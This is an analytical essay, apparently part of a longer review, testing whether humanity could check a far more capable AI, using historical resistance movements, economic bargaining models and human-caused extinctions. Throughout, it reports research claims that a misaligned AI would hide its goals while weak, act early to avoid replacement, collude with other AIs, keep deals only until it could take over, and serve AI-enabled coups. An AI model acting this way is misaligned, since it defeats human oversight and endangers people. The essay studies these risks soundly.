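Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, and Maria Stephan spent two years compiling data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* recounts that Chenoweth had believed violence worked better and was challenged at a workshop to prove it.

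*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers a larger set of 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. The results were similar for the 565 that had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

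Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones even after allowing for the type of regime, its military capacity and how much it represses people. This is a reply to the objection that peaceful methods may look better than they are because people use them mainly where the government is already weak. Chenoweth's preferred explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, from more parts of society, and so have more ways to win over the regime's supporters. In Serbia in 2000, for example, the security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

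These defections help to explain the *3.5 per cent rule*. According to the encyclopedia article *Erica Chenoweth*, every campaign in the original data that gained the active participation of at least 3.5 per cent of the population succeeded. In a country with a million civilians and 10,000 soldiers, where each soldier counts for 20 civilians, the ruler's power, S, is 200,000, while 3.5 per cent of the civilians have a power of only 35,000. But each soldier who changes sides moves 20 units of power from the ruler to the opposition, so the opposition becomes stronger once about 41 per cent of the army has defected. If soldiers refuse to fight but don't join the opposition, more than 82 per cent of them have to refuse.

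The 3.5 per cent figure is a pattern in past cases, not a law. People are more willing to join a movement that already seems to be winning, so high participation may partly result from success.

Resistance has become less effective. In the 1990s, 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Since 2010, less than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, and can use digital tools to identify dissidents. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average nonviolent campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. Social media can gather a crowd quickly, but it does not create an organisation that can plan and negotiate. Recent movements also rely too heavily on demonstrations.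 Boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more, as Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports, and organisation and training sometimes matter more than money.

The two explanations are hard to separate, since surveillance is one reason organising is difficult. Either way, even nonviolent campaigns have fully succeeded only about half the time since 1900. The data leave out many cases in which the check works without a mass campaign, as when voters remove a government or a ruler gives way for fear of a revolt. They also leave out resistance that a government suppressed before it could grow into a mass campaign.

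### Colonial conquest

Hume's other example of the strong throwing off the restraints of justice was how Europeans treated the people he called "barbarous Indians". He wrote that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to "imagine" that they were to these people as humans are to animals. The European conquests are the most serious evidence against premise 4, because small groups of people repeatedly gained lasting control over much larger societies.

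Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec Empire fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands. Guns, steel and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage, but probably not large enough to explain these results. The engineer Frederick Lanchester showed that if every soldier can attack any enemy, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. An army outnumbered ten to one would then need soldiers a hundred times as effective to match its enemy.

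The Spaniards won largely because their opponents did not act together. Cortés recruited tens of thousands of allies from peoples who resented Aztec rule, so the coalition of the weak formed on his side. A recent civil war and new diseases had weakened the Incas. Their armies took orders from the emperor, so they lost much of their ability to respond when Pizarro captured him. Both cases fit the coalition condition with a very large N and a small c.

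The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers. Many of these soldiers rebelled in 1857, but the rebellion failed because enough others stayed loyal. The British still needed Indians to run the country, and the independence movement of the following century exploited this dependence by organising boycotts and strikes.

Aboriginal Australians had less to bargain with. The settlers mainly wanted land, which they could take without anyone's cooperation. Some later used Aboriginal labour, but refusing to work was a weak threat against settlers who would have been content if Aboriginal people were not there at all. Aboriginal communities were also small and scattered, which made it hard to form a large coalition.

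Most European colonies eventually became independent, but often too late for the people who had lost the most. Peru became independent almost three centuries after Pizarro's conquest, and its new leaders were mainly descendants of the colonists. By then, disease, war and forced labour had killed a large part of the original population.

The conquerors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had better technology, organisation and resistance to disease. These cases show that similar intelligence is not enough to protect people from a stronger group, though they don't show what a gap in intelligence would do. Bengio claims that differences among people do not generally have drastic results. This is true of individuals in a functioning society, but much less true of relations between societies.

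### Dictatorships and corporations

Many tyrants die in office, which is puzzling if they depend on their subjects. La Boétie answered that a tyrant does not need everyone's support. Five or six people advise him and share in his plunder. Another 600 profit under them, and 6,000 under the 600, until almost as many people may benefit from the tyranny as would prefer to be free. Each person in this chain helps control those below. An official in the middle who defects gives up a comfortable position and risks punishment by colleagues who stay loyal.

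Outside help can also make a ruler less dependent on his own people. In 2011, Bahrain's monarchy crushed a mass nonviolent movement with the support of troops from neighbouring countries. The same year, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria used military force against peaceful protesters. With Russian and Iranian help, it survived more than 13 years of civil war before armed rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

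Even dictators face some check on their power, because their closest supporters can turn on them. La Boétie observed that Roman emperors' own guards killed more emperors than they saved. This limits how long one man can rule, but it does little for his subjects if the next emperor is just as cruel.

A corporation rarely has more power than the public it harms, but it gets its way because the public doesn't act. Suppose a change in the law would earn a company £30 million a year by costing each of its 10 million customers £3. The company can afford a team of lobbyists, while few customers would give up an afternoon to save £3. Olson's free-rider problem favours small groups with a lot at stake over large groups whose members each have little at stake.

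People may also not know there is anything to resist. Bengio repeats Russell's example of fossil fuel companies that deceived the public for decades and did enormous harm in pursuit of profit. Governments could have restrained the companies at any time, but many voters doubted the danger, and many benefited from cheap fuel. The example is relevant to misaligned AI because the companies could avoid restraint by delaying a response, without having to defeat anyone.

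### When the check works

These cases support a narrower version of premise 4. Many weaker people can usually stop one person from dominating them, but only if their combined power is greater, they recognise the threat, and enough of them can communicate and trust one another to act. Against a ruler with an army, they also need a way to win over his supporters or deprive him of something he needs.

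People can check the powerful partly because human capabilities are similar. No one can outfight more than a few others, and no one can run a country alone. A general, however brilliant, cannot drive every tank and repair every radio himself, and his soldiers understand enough of what he is doing to object to it. But similar capability does not guarantee that people will cooperate or stop a group from becoming far more powerful than its neighbours. Rulers also depend on other people partly because of the technology they have, and automation could reduce that dependence.

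Checking the powerful can also take a long time. A foraging band can deal with a bully in days, but a movement against a dictatorship may need years of preparation, and most such movements that succeed today will have followed others that failed. People can recover from those failures if enough of them survive to try again. This check therefore protects people much better against oppression than against fast or irreversible harm.

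## Whether those checks would hold against a more capable AI

Premise 5 of Bengio's argument is that people could not restrain a far more capable AI the way they restrain one another. Checks on powerful people have worked when the many were stronger than the few, saw the danger in time and managed to act together. It has also helped when the many could withhold something the few needed. Any of these conditions might not hold with an AI, and the absence of one could be enough for the check to fail.

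### Strength in numbers

The coalition condition is cNw > S. If N is the world's 8 billion people and each has a power (w) of 1, people can stop an AI with the power of 800 million people if more than one in ten of them act against it. They could not stop an AI with the power of 10 billion people even if everyone on Earth acted together.

Getting even one in ten people to act would be hard. By Chenoweth's count, the average nonviolent campaign since 2010 has involved 1.3 per cent of a country's population at its peak. Some people may also take the AI's side. Bengio says in the FAQ that unplugging a dangerous AI could be difficult partly because people who depend on its services might resist. If a billion people defend an AI that has the power of 800 million, S rises to 1.8 billion and N falls to 7 billion, so 26 per cent of the rest have to act.

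On the other hand, an engineer who can cut the electricity to a data centre has far more power over an AI than a protester in the street. If 100,000 people in such positions each had as much power over the AI as 10,000 ordinary people, together they would have as much power as a billion ordinary people and could stop the weaker AI by themselves. But this works only while the AI runs on machines they control, and software is easy to copy to other machines.

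A human ruler can also lose power through defection, as when the Serbian security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. Copies of an AI that share an objective have no comparable reason to change sides. People would have to overcome all of S unless they could hack or retrain the copies.

### Noticing the threat in time

An AI's power may grow while people organise. Suppose it starts with Karnofsky's 317 million copies, each as powerful as one person. At first, 4 per cent of humanity could stop it. If the number of copies doubles every year, a movement that takes three years to organise will need 32 per cent of humanity. After five years, all 8 billion people will be too few.

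Bengio and colleagues argue that it would be rational for an AI with a dangerous objective to hide its goals and appear aligned while it was weaker than people. They also say that it might act against people too early, without being certain that its plan would work, if it knew that its developers were about to replace it with a new version. A failed attempt could be the clearest warning people get, but they cannot rely on one happening.

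A threat can also be hard to notice even if nobody is hiding it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI plotting against them. Companies and governments would hand over one task after another to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply. The economy might grow quickly and people might be richer than ever while their influence over what happened next shrank, with no obvious point at which to start resisting.

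In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that such scenarios are implausible because they contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the expectation of superhuman AI could set off political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*.

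This is a good objection to any forecast in which people only watch, but it does not show that their opposition would succeed. Many people have known for decades that fossil fuels cause harm, and the companies that sold them still delayed restrictions. Opposition is also likely to be most effective early on, while strikes are still disruptive, but that is when the danger is easiest to doubt.

### Acting together

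In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio points out that if people could coordinate perfectly, they would not need to solve the alignment problem, because they could refuse to run any experiment with a real chance of creating an uncontrollable AI. But humanity is "not a single mind but billions of them", divided into companies and countries with their own aims.

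Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put anyone who limits AI's role at a disadvantage. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in charge of its defences may fear a rival with faster machines. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The metaphor fits a single decision-maker best, because a country that would be happy to stay outside may go through if it expects its rival to.

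An AI could also influence the coalition directly. Bengio and colleagues note that in a government or company with a strict hierarchy, an AI need only influence the leaders, because they direct everyone else. A dictator might cooperate with an AI in exchange for better weapons. Large groups of people usually act together through hierarchy, so the organisations best able to resist an AI could also be the ones it could neutralise by winning over a few people. A loose movement has no such weak point, but the recent record of protest suggests that it is worse at planning and negotiating.

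### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. Wages and other payments for work have made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century. Most people have money to buy coffee mainly because somebody needs their work.

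States have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that relies on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this kind of dependence helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. They contrast these cases with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, so they don't need to tax their citizens much and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

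If AI did most of the work, any government could end up in a similar position, living on taxes from AI companies. It might no longer need human soldiers either. Governments now have to avoid antagonising the groups their police and soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove both restraints. AI surveillance might also let a government break up a protest movement before it grew large enough to matter.

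In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably but decide very little. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if a field earns a farmer £1,000 a year from wheat, but an AI company could earn £10,000 a year by covering it with solar panels, the company can easily afford to buy it. If this happens to enough fields, bread becomes expensive, and people whose labour nobody wants have no wages to buy it with.

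A government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would not solve the problem, because people would then depend entirely on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that states do look after people they don't need. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, partly because they vote. But retired people also have children who care about them, and most workers expect to retire one day. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, but it was already one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens and relies on their work. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so nobody knows how long voting rights would protect them in one that could. Kulveit and colleagues make a convincing case that people would lose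 an important protection, but a weaker one that the remaining protections would then fail.

The institutions as a whole could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Alignment in the sense of premise 1 would therefore not be enough to prevent this drift.

### Coups that need few accomplices

A small group of people could gain the same independence much faster. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), start from the fact that anyone who seizes power needs other people to help or at least to stand aside. They describe three ways in which AI could change this:

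- A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army and government later adopt. If those systems helped to design their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

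Machines could replace almost all of the lower ranks in La Boétie's chain of supporters, and with them the people who might have defected.

The AI in such a coup could be perfectly aligned with the person using it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) treats this as one half of a dilemma. An AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task might take over if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, because an AI that reliably follows instructions will also follow bad ones. They think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid increasing the risk of misuse.

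The two dangers can also combine. If a president replaces the army with obedient machines whose objective later turns out to be slightly wrong, no human soldiers will be left to notice that an order makes no sense and ignore it.

### Other AIs as a counterweight

People might not have to face a rogue AI alone. Bengio accepts in the FAQ that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter one that went wrong. If the other AIs contribute a power of A, the coalition condition becomes

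cNw + A > S.

Suppose there are ten AIs, each with the power of a billion people, and one turns against humanity. The other nine together have nine times its power, even without human help. On this view, a world of many AIs would be like a human society, in which no individual can defeat the rest.

Bengio worries most that one AI could suddenly get far ahead of all the others, because someone might find a better algorithm and run it on the enormous computing resources that already exist. If the rogue AI in the example had the power of 20 billion people, the other nine AIs and all of humanity would together have the power of only 17 billion. Humanity and the other AIs are therefore best able to counter a rogue AI if progress is gradual and the leading developers stay close in capability.

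The outcome also depends on whether defending is as easy as attacking. In the 2024 essay, Bengio considers the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people than bad. One reply is that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee a well-behaved AI. Another is that the attacker chooses the weapon, and a rogue AI might secretly prepare an engineered virus and release it without warning. Bengio and colleagues think that friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but that testing and manufacturing it would still take months or years. Human attackers seldom use such weapons, partly because a virus could kill their own side, but a virus couldn't infect an AI.

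The coalition condition leaves this out, because it treats a unit of power as equally useful for protecting people and for killing them. A group of friendly AIs might be certain to win eventually but still be unable to save most of the people they were defending. However, an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a good reason not to start an epidemic.

The remaining danger is that the other AIs might join in. Bengio and colleagues argue that AIs would collude at people's expense whenever this helped each of them achieve its goals, even if nobody had programmed them to. They might also trust one another more easily than people do, since they can communicate quickly and may be able to inspect each other's internal workings. If eight of the ten AIs sided against people, S would be 8 billion and A 2 billion, so more than 75 per cent of humanity would have to act.

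AIs with different objectives would also have reasons not to collude. Each would have to worry about what the others would do to it once they had overpowered the people, and any of them could gain people's trust by exposing the plan. How much protection this gives depends on how different the AIs are. If nine of the ten come from the same company, or from companies that use the same training methods, they may share a fault. The agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied a teammate's cheating, which suggests that AIs may not act as independent checks on one another.

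### Why a superintelligence might not take everything

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that people could survive even an AI too strong for them to resist. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson uses four models to examine when this AI would still do better by restraining itself, and makes people's position weaker in each.

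In the first model, people can still punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI decides whether to buy zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. If a theft costs them £100 and punishing it costs £60, they will punish the AI, so it will buy the zinc because it expects this. If punishing the theft costs £150, they won't do it, so the AI will steal.

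In the second model, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the local AI takes everything, they leave. It may do better to *skim*, taking only part of their zinc so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

In the third model, people cannot leave, but the AI still has what Olson called an *encompassing interest* in their output. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce much again, so the AI may prefer to tax them, much as a settled warlord taxes a province from which a passing bandit would take everything.

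The second and third models have the same mathematics. Let G be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, L what it gets in each later period, and T what it gets every period if it takes only part. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of receiving one unit in the next period, so a more patient AI has a higher δ. Restraint pays if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ G + δL / (1 − δ),

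which simplifies to δ(G − L) ≥ G − T. Thompson assumes that G > T > L, so a sufficiently patient AI will restrain itself. An AI would probably be very patient, in Thompson's view, because it has no natural lifespan. It follows that designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire by making a powerful AI more inclined to plunder.

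In the fourth model, the AI lacks even this long-term interest, because it has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on, so there is hardly anything to steal, and they offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson bases this on the economist Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6. The AI will pay in advance if it values a later benefit at 60 per cent or more of the same benefit now. One weakness is that the game ends when people deliver the zinc. An AI strong enough to take all their zinc could presumably take back its payment as well, unless they had already used it.

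Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

### An example with taxes and seizure

As a simple example of the third model, suppose people produce 100 units per period if they expect to keep everything, and 100(1 − t) if the AI takes a share t. The AI then receives 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is one half. At that share, people produce 50 units and the AI takes 25. Alternatively, the AI can let people produce 100 units that they expect to keep, then seize them all and get nothing afterwards.

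Taking 25 in every period is worth 25/(1 − δ), which is more than the 100 from seizing everything if δ is above 0.75. With δ = 0.99, it is worth 2,500, or 25 times as much. A patient AI would leave people with half of a much smaller output, but it would not destroy them.

Now suppose the AI can itself also use people's land and energy. After seizing everything, it gets L in each later period, and restraint is worthwhile only if δ is at least 75/(100 − L).

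| What the AI earns each period by using the land and energy itself | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.99 |
| 30 | No discount factor is high enough |

If the AI can earn 30 per period on its own, it does better without people in every period, not just the first. With δ = 0.99, seizing everything is worth 100 + 0.99 × 30/0.01 = 3,070, compared with 2,500 for taxing. The advantage of seizing grows from 570 to 5,070 when δ rises to 0.999, so patience no longer protects people and instead gives the AI more to gain by getting rid of them.

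### How Thompson handles a self-sufficient AI

Thompson's models exclude this case by assuming that L is always less than T. That assumption is reasonable as long as what people produce is the only valuable thing they have. It fails once the AI can make better use of the resources that keep them alive.

Thompson comes closest to an answer in a footnote about comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, its computing power might be more valuable for designing spacecraft, so it would gain by leaving zinc production to them. This standard economic argument for trade assumes that each side keeps its own resources. But here the AI decides whether people keep their land and electricity, and it might get more zinc by giving both to a simple machine.

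The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that Smith allows for an exception much like the one in the example. If energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. Trade might also end by itself. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents an economic model in which people and weaker AIs do not adopt the products of much more powerful AIs and get no benefit from them. If so, trade would give the powerful AIs no reason to spare anyone.

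In the conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to pollute less, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But an AI that nobody can punish could take whatever they offered, unless it was something only living people could provide, and a self-sufficient AI needs nothing like that. Thompson also argues that an AI that enslaved people would feed and educate them to keep them productive. This also depends on people being worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

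Several AIs might still respect people's property because they wanted secure property among themselves. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who hopes that people could live on the income from what they own under a law all parties accept. But settlers in Australia enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Aboriginal people, which is a discouraging precedent.

Thompson's models include several stages at which a selfish AI would gain by leaving people alive, which is a good reason to doubt that power and misalignment lead straight to disaster. However, the models do not reliably predict what happens once an AI can replace human labour, the situation that worries Bengio most.

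### How much leverage people would need

Mohseni's own model includes both the value of people's work and the damage they could do. People and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The AI's *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour and institutions. Let x be the smallest share of resources that both keeps people as well off as they were before AI and sustains the work the AI needs from them. If the AI doesn't care about people and they cannot harm it, a deal that leaves both sides better off exists only if

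θ < 1 − x.

Suppose x is a tenth, because AI has made the resources in people's hands ten times as productive. The AI gives up a tenth of its output by leaving people that share, so it gains from the deal only if it would lose more than a tenth without people. An AI that could keep 80 per cent of its productivity without them would make the deal, but one that could keep 95 per cent would not. The AI's capability affects this choice only by changing how well it could do without people.

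A fully independent AI would still have a reason to leave people a tenth if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of its output. If the AI produces 100 units and people can destroy 20, the threat is large enough. If the AI's output grows to 1,000 units, the same damage is only 2 per cent, which is too little unless people can by then live as well as before on less than 2 per cent of the resources. In this model, people's safety depends on whether AI raises their productivity as fast as it raises the AI's output.

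Bargaining alone guarantees people only what they would get if the talks broke down, and a powerful AI can make that very bad. People could therefore accept a deal and still be worse off than they were before AI. When a shopkeeper pays a gang for protection, both sides prefer the deal to a fight, but the shopkeeper would be better off if the gang had never existed. Mohseni therefore compares the outcome with the world before AI instead of with a war.

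Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that people's leverage declines as AI becomes more capable. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing. Sam Altman expects people to have a lasting advantage because people care about other people. That could keep nurses and musicians employed, but their customers would also be people, who could pay only if they still owned or produced something of value. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI with no need for people has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if the AI can easily get its resources elsewhere, but much less so if people control the resources it wants.

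If people's leverage declines, a lasting deal will also be hard to make, because a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to keep a bargain only until it can take over. People who foresaw this would have a reason to act while they could still seriously damage the AI, and an AI that expected them to would have a reason to strike first.

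## What extinctions caused by humans show about an AI's treatment of people

Premise 6 of Bengio's argument is about what has happened to other species. In Russell's gorilla problem, the best-known version, gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Bengio uses the example in the FAQ to explain how an AI could harm people without having that as its goal. He says people are driving gorillas towards extinction as a side effect of more pressing goals such as profit. People want the timber, farmland and minerals in the places where gorillas live.

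An AI might one day stand in the same relation to people as people do to gorillas. It would be far more capable than people, and its own goals would require some of the land, energy and materials that people need to live. The record of extinctions is good evidence that this could end badly for people, but it is much less clear whether it is evidence that it probably would.

People have occasionally tried to wipe out another kind of organism. They eradicated the smallpox virus, and in the nineteenth century the Tasmanian government paid a bounty for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. In both cases people saw the target as a threat. An AI might see people the same way if it has reason to think they might switch it off.

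### Large mammals and the spread of humans

The largest losses happened before anyone kept records. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. The others included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial.

Svenning and colleagues argue that climate change had little to do with these extinctions, although many of the animals disappeared around the end of the last ice age. Large mammals had already lived through many ice ages, some of them colder. Elephants and their relatives had been in Europe for about 18 million years and in North America for about 16 million. The extinctions also wiped out many large animals but very few plants and small animals, which a harsher climate should have harmed too. They happened at very different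 times: mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, from about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and 600 years ago in New Zealand. In places that no earlier human species had reached, the well-dated extinctions always happened around the time modern humans arrived or later.

Not everyone accepts this. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks*, a study of South American fossils, calls the evidence there inconclusive on whether hunting, climate or both caused the extinctions. In Australia, there is very little direct evidence of hunting. One of the few pieces was a cut on the shin bone of an extinct kangaroo from a cave in Western Australia, which Michael Archer and others had interpreted as a sign of butchery. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, scanned the bone again and found that it had dried out and cracked before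 anyone cut it. They now think people were probably collecting fossils.

This removes a piece of evidence for hunting in Australia, but it isn't strong evidence against hunting, because few traces of a hunt would last for 40,000 years. The main evidence that humans caused the extinctions is that extinctions followed their arrival on one landmass after another, and a single site can do little to weaken that pattern.

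The hunters probably did not know that they were driving species to extinction. People and the animals they hunted often lived side by side for thousands of years, so Svenning and colleagues reject the idea of a "blitzkrieg" that killed everything within a few centuries. Large animals breed slowly, so killing slightly too many is enough to wipe them out eventually. If hunting makes a population of 100,000 mammoths shrink by 0.2 per cent a year, the last one dies after about 5,750 years. During one hunter's forty years of hunting, the population falls by only about 8 per cent, which nobody could notice without a census.

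### Recorded extinctions and their causes

The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. They found that the extinction rate among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and has fallen since (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and three-quarters of the extinctions on continents were in rivers and lakes (Mongabay, 2025, *A slowdown, not salvation*). The pattern is similar for genera, which are groups of closely related species. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that 102 genera have died out since 1500, most rapidly in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

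People were far more powerful in 2000 than in 1900, yet extinctions had not kept rising, so a stronger species does not always cause more extinctions as it gains power. Wiens attributes this partly to conservation. Another possible explanation is that many of the most vulnerable island species had already died out. The main threat has also changed, from animals that people brought to islands to habitat destruction on continents, where a species may dwindle for a long time before it disappears. Saban and Wiens conclude that past extinctions are a poor guide to which groups of plants and animals are in danger now. If so, they are unlikely to be a precise guide to how an AI would treat people.

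*Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter* (Bellard, Marino and Courchamp, 2022) explains that the ranking of causes of extinction depends on the period. Overhunting was the main cause of extinction among the large mammals of the ice age. Introduced species are the leading cause of extinctions since 1500, especially on islands. For species in danger today, the leading threat is habitat loss, followed by overexploitation, including hunting and fishing.

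These rankings are less certain than they appear. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) examined 981 species that were extinct or survived only in captivity. Introduced species were the only cause in 9 per cent of cases and a definite, likely or possible contributor in another 26 per cent, so most of the losses had other causes. The paper also mentions a reanalysis of an older dataset that raised the share of extinctions linked to introduced species from 2 to 25 per cent.

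For the comparison with AI, how little people intended matters more than which cause ranks first. Hunters mean to kill animals, though seldom all of them. A farmer who clears a forest may not mean to kill any, and sailors whose ship brings rats to an island may not know the rats are there. People can even fail to recognise the cause afterwards. Hunters killed far too many great auks, large flightless seabirds. Yet *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* quotes the nineteenth-century naturalist James Orton, who wondered whether geological upheaval, other animals or the climate had wiped them out, and did not mention hunting.

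### How pest control killed a snail

*Partula turgida* was a small tree snail from Raiatea, an island in French Polynesia. Its extinction began with a reasonable aim:

1. People brought the giant African land snail to Pacific islands, partly for food.
2. It spread and ate crops, so the authorities wanted to reduce its numbers.
3. They released the rosy wolfsnail, a predator from the Americas, because it eats other snails.
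4. The wolfsnail also ate the native snails, which were smaller, bred slowly and had no defence against it.
5. *Partula turgida* disappeared from the wild. The last one died at London Zoo in 1996.

According to Peh and Bird, the wolfsnail wiped out 51 native snail species from a single family in less than ten years. Nobody had anything against these snails, but the authorities wanted fewer pests and their objective did not include them. This is much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which an optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. Here, though, the people responsible gained very little in return, and there is little evidence that the wolfsnail controlled the pest.

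### Whether intelligence decides which species die out

The main objection to comparing AI with humans is that superior intelligence does not determine which species drives another extinct. The wolfsnail, for example, is not intelligent. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who are AI researchers, make this objection in a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*. Late in the Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues know of no species other than humans that drove a less intelligent one extinct.

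They also reject the picture of nature as a ladder on which each species dominates those below. Species depend on one another in a web, and natural selection often favours cooperation between them. When one species does wipe out another, they say, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI does none of these:

- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and buildings.
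- AI cannot physically hunt people. It could kill large numbers if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but people would have to build such systems first and could refuse to.
- AI's effect on the climate is up to people, since "data centers do not build themselves".

Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would presumably understand that it needs people as much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen, so it would want to preserve humanity. They accept that an AI might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the rest of the supply chain all ran without human labour. But they expect such an economy to take a long time to build, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think people would have a chance to intervene at each major step.

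Richards and colleagues are right that intelligence itself does not kill other species, and it is wrong to say that more intelligent species "naturally" eliminate less intelligent ones. Bengio's argument, however, requires only that a powerful agent can destroy others as a side effect. The Devonian plants are an excellent example because they had no goals. Intelligence matters in the human case because it let people spread to every continent and change their methods far faster than other animals could evolve defences.

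The list of causes also leaves out introduced species, unless "changing a habitat" is read broadly enough to include them. Authorities in the Pacific drove native snail species extinct without hunting them, by introducing a predatory snail. Similarly, an AI without a body could kill people if it got someone to release an engineered virus.

The comparison with plants is less comforting than Richards and colleagues intend. People depend on plants for oxygen but have still cleared vast forests and driven plant species extinct, because they can do without most individual plants and species. An AI that needed human labour might likewise preserve a workforce and disregard everyone else.

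Their strongest point is that people have time to intervene while an AI still depends on them. The language models that failed to load a dishwasher are still a long way from running a chip factory. But that time helps only if people use it, and they may not, because each step towards automation will be profitable for somebody. The conditions they set out are better read as describing when the danger would begin than as a reason to think it never will.

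### Mutual benefit and conservation

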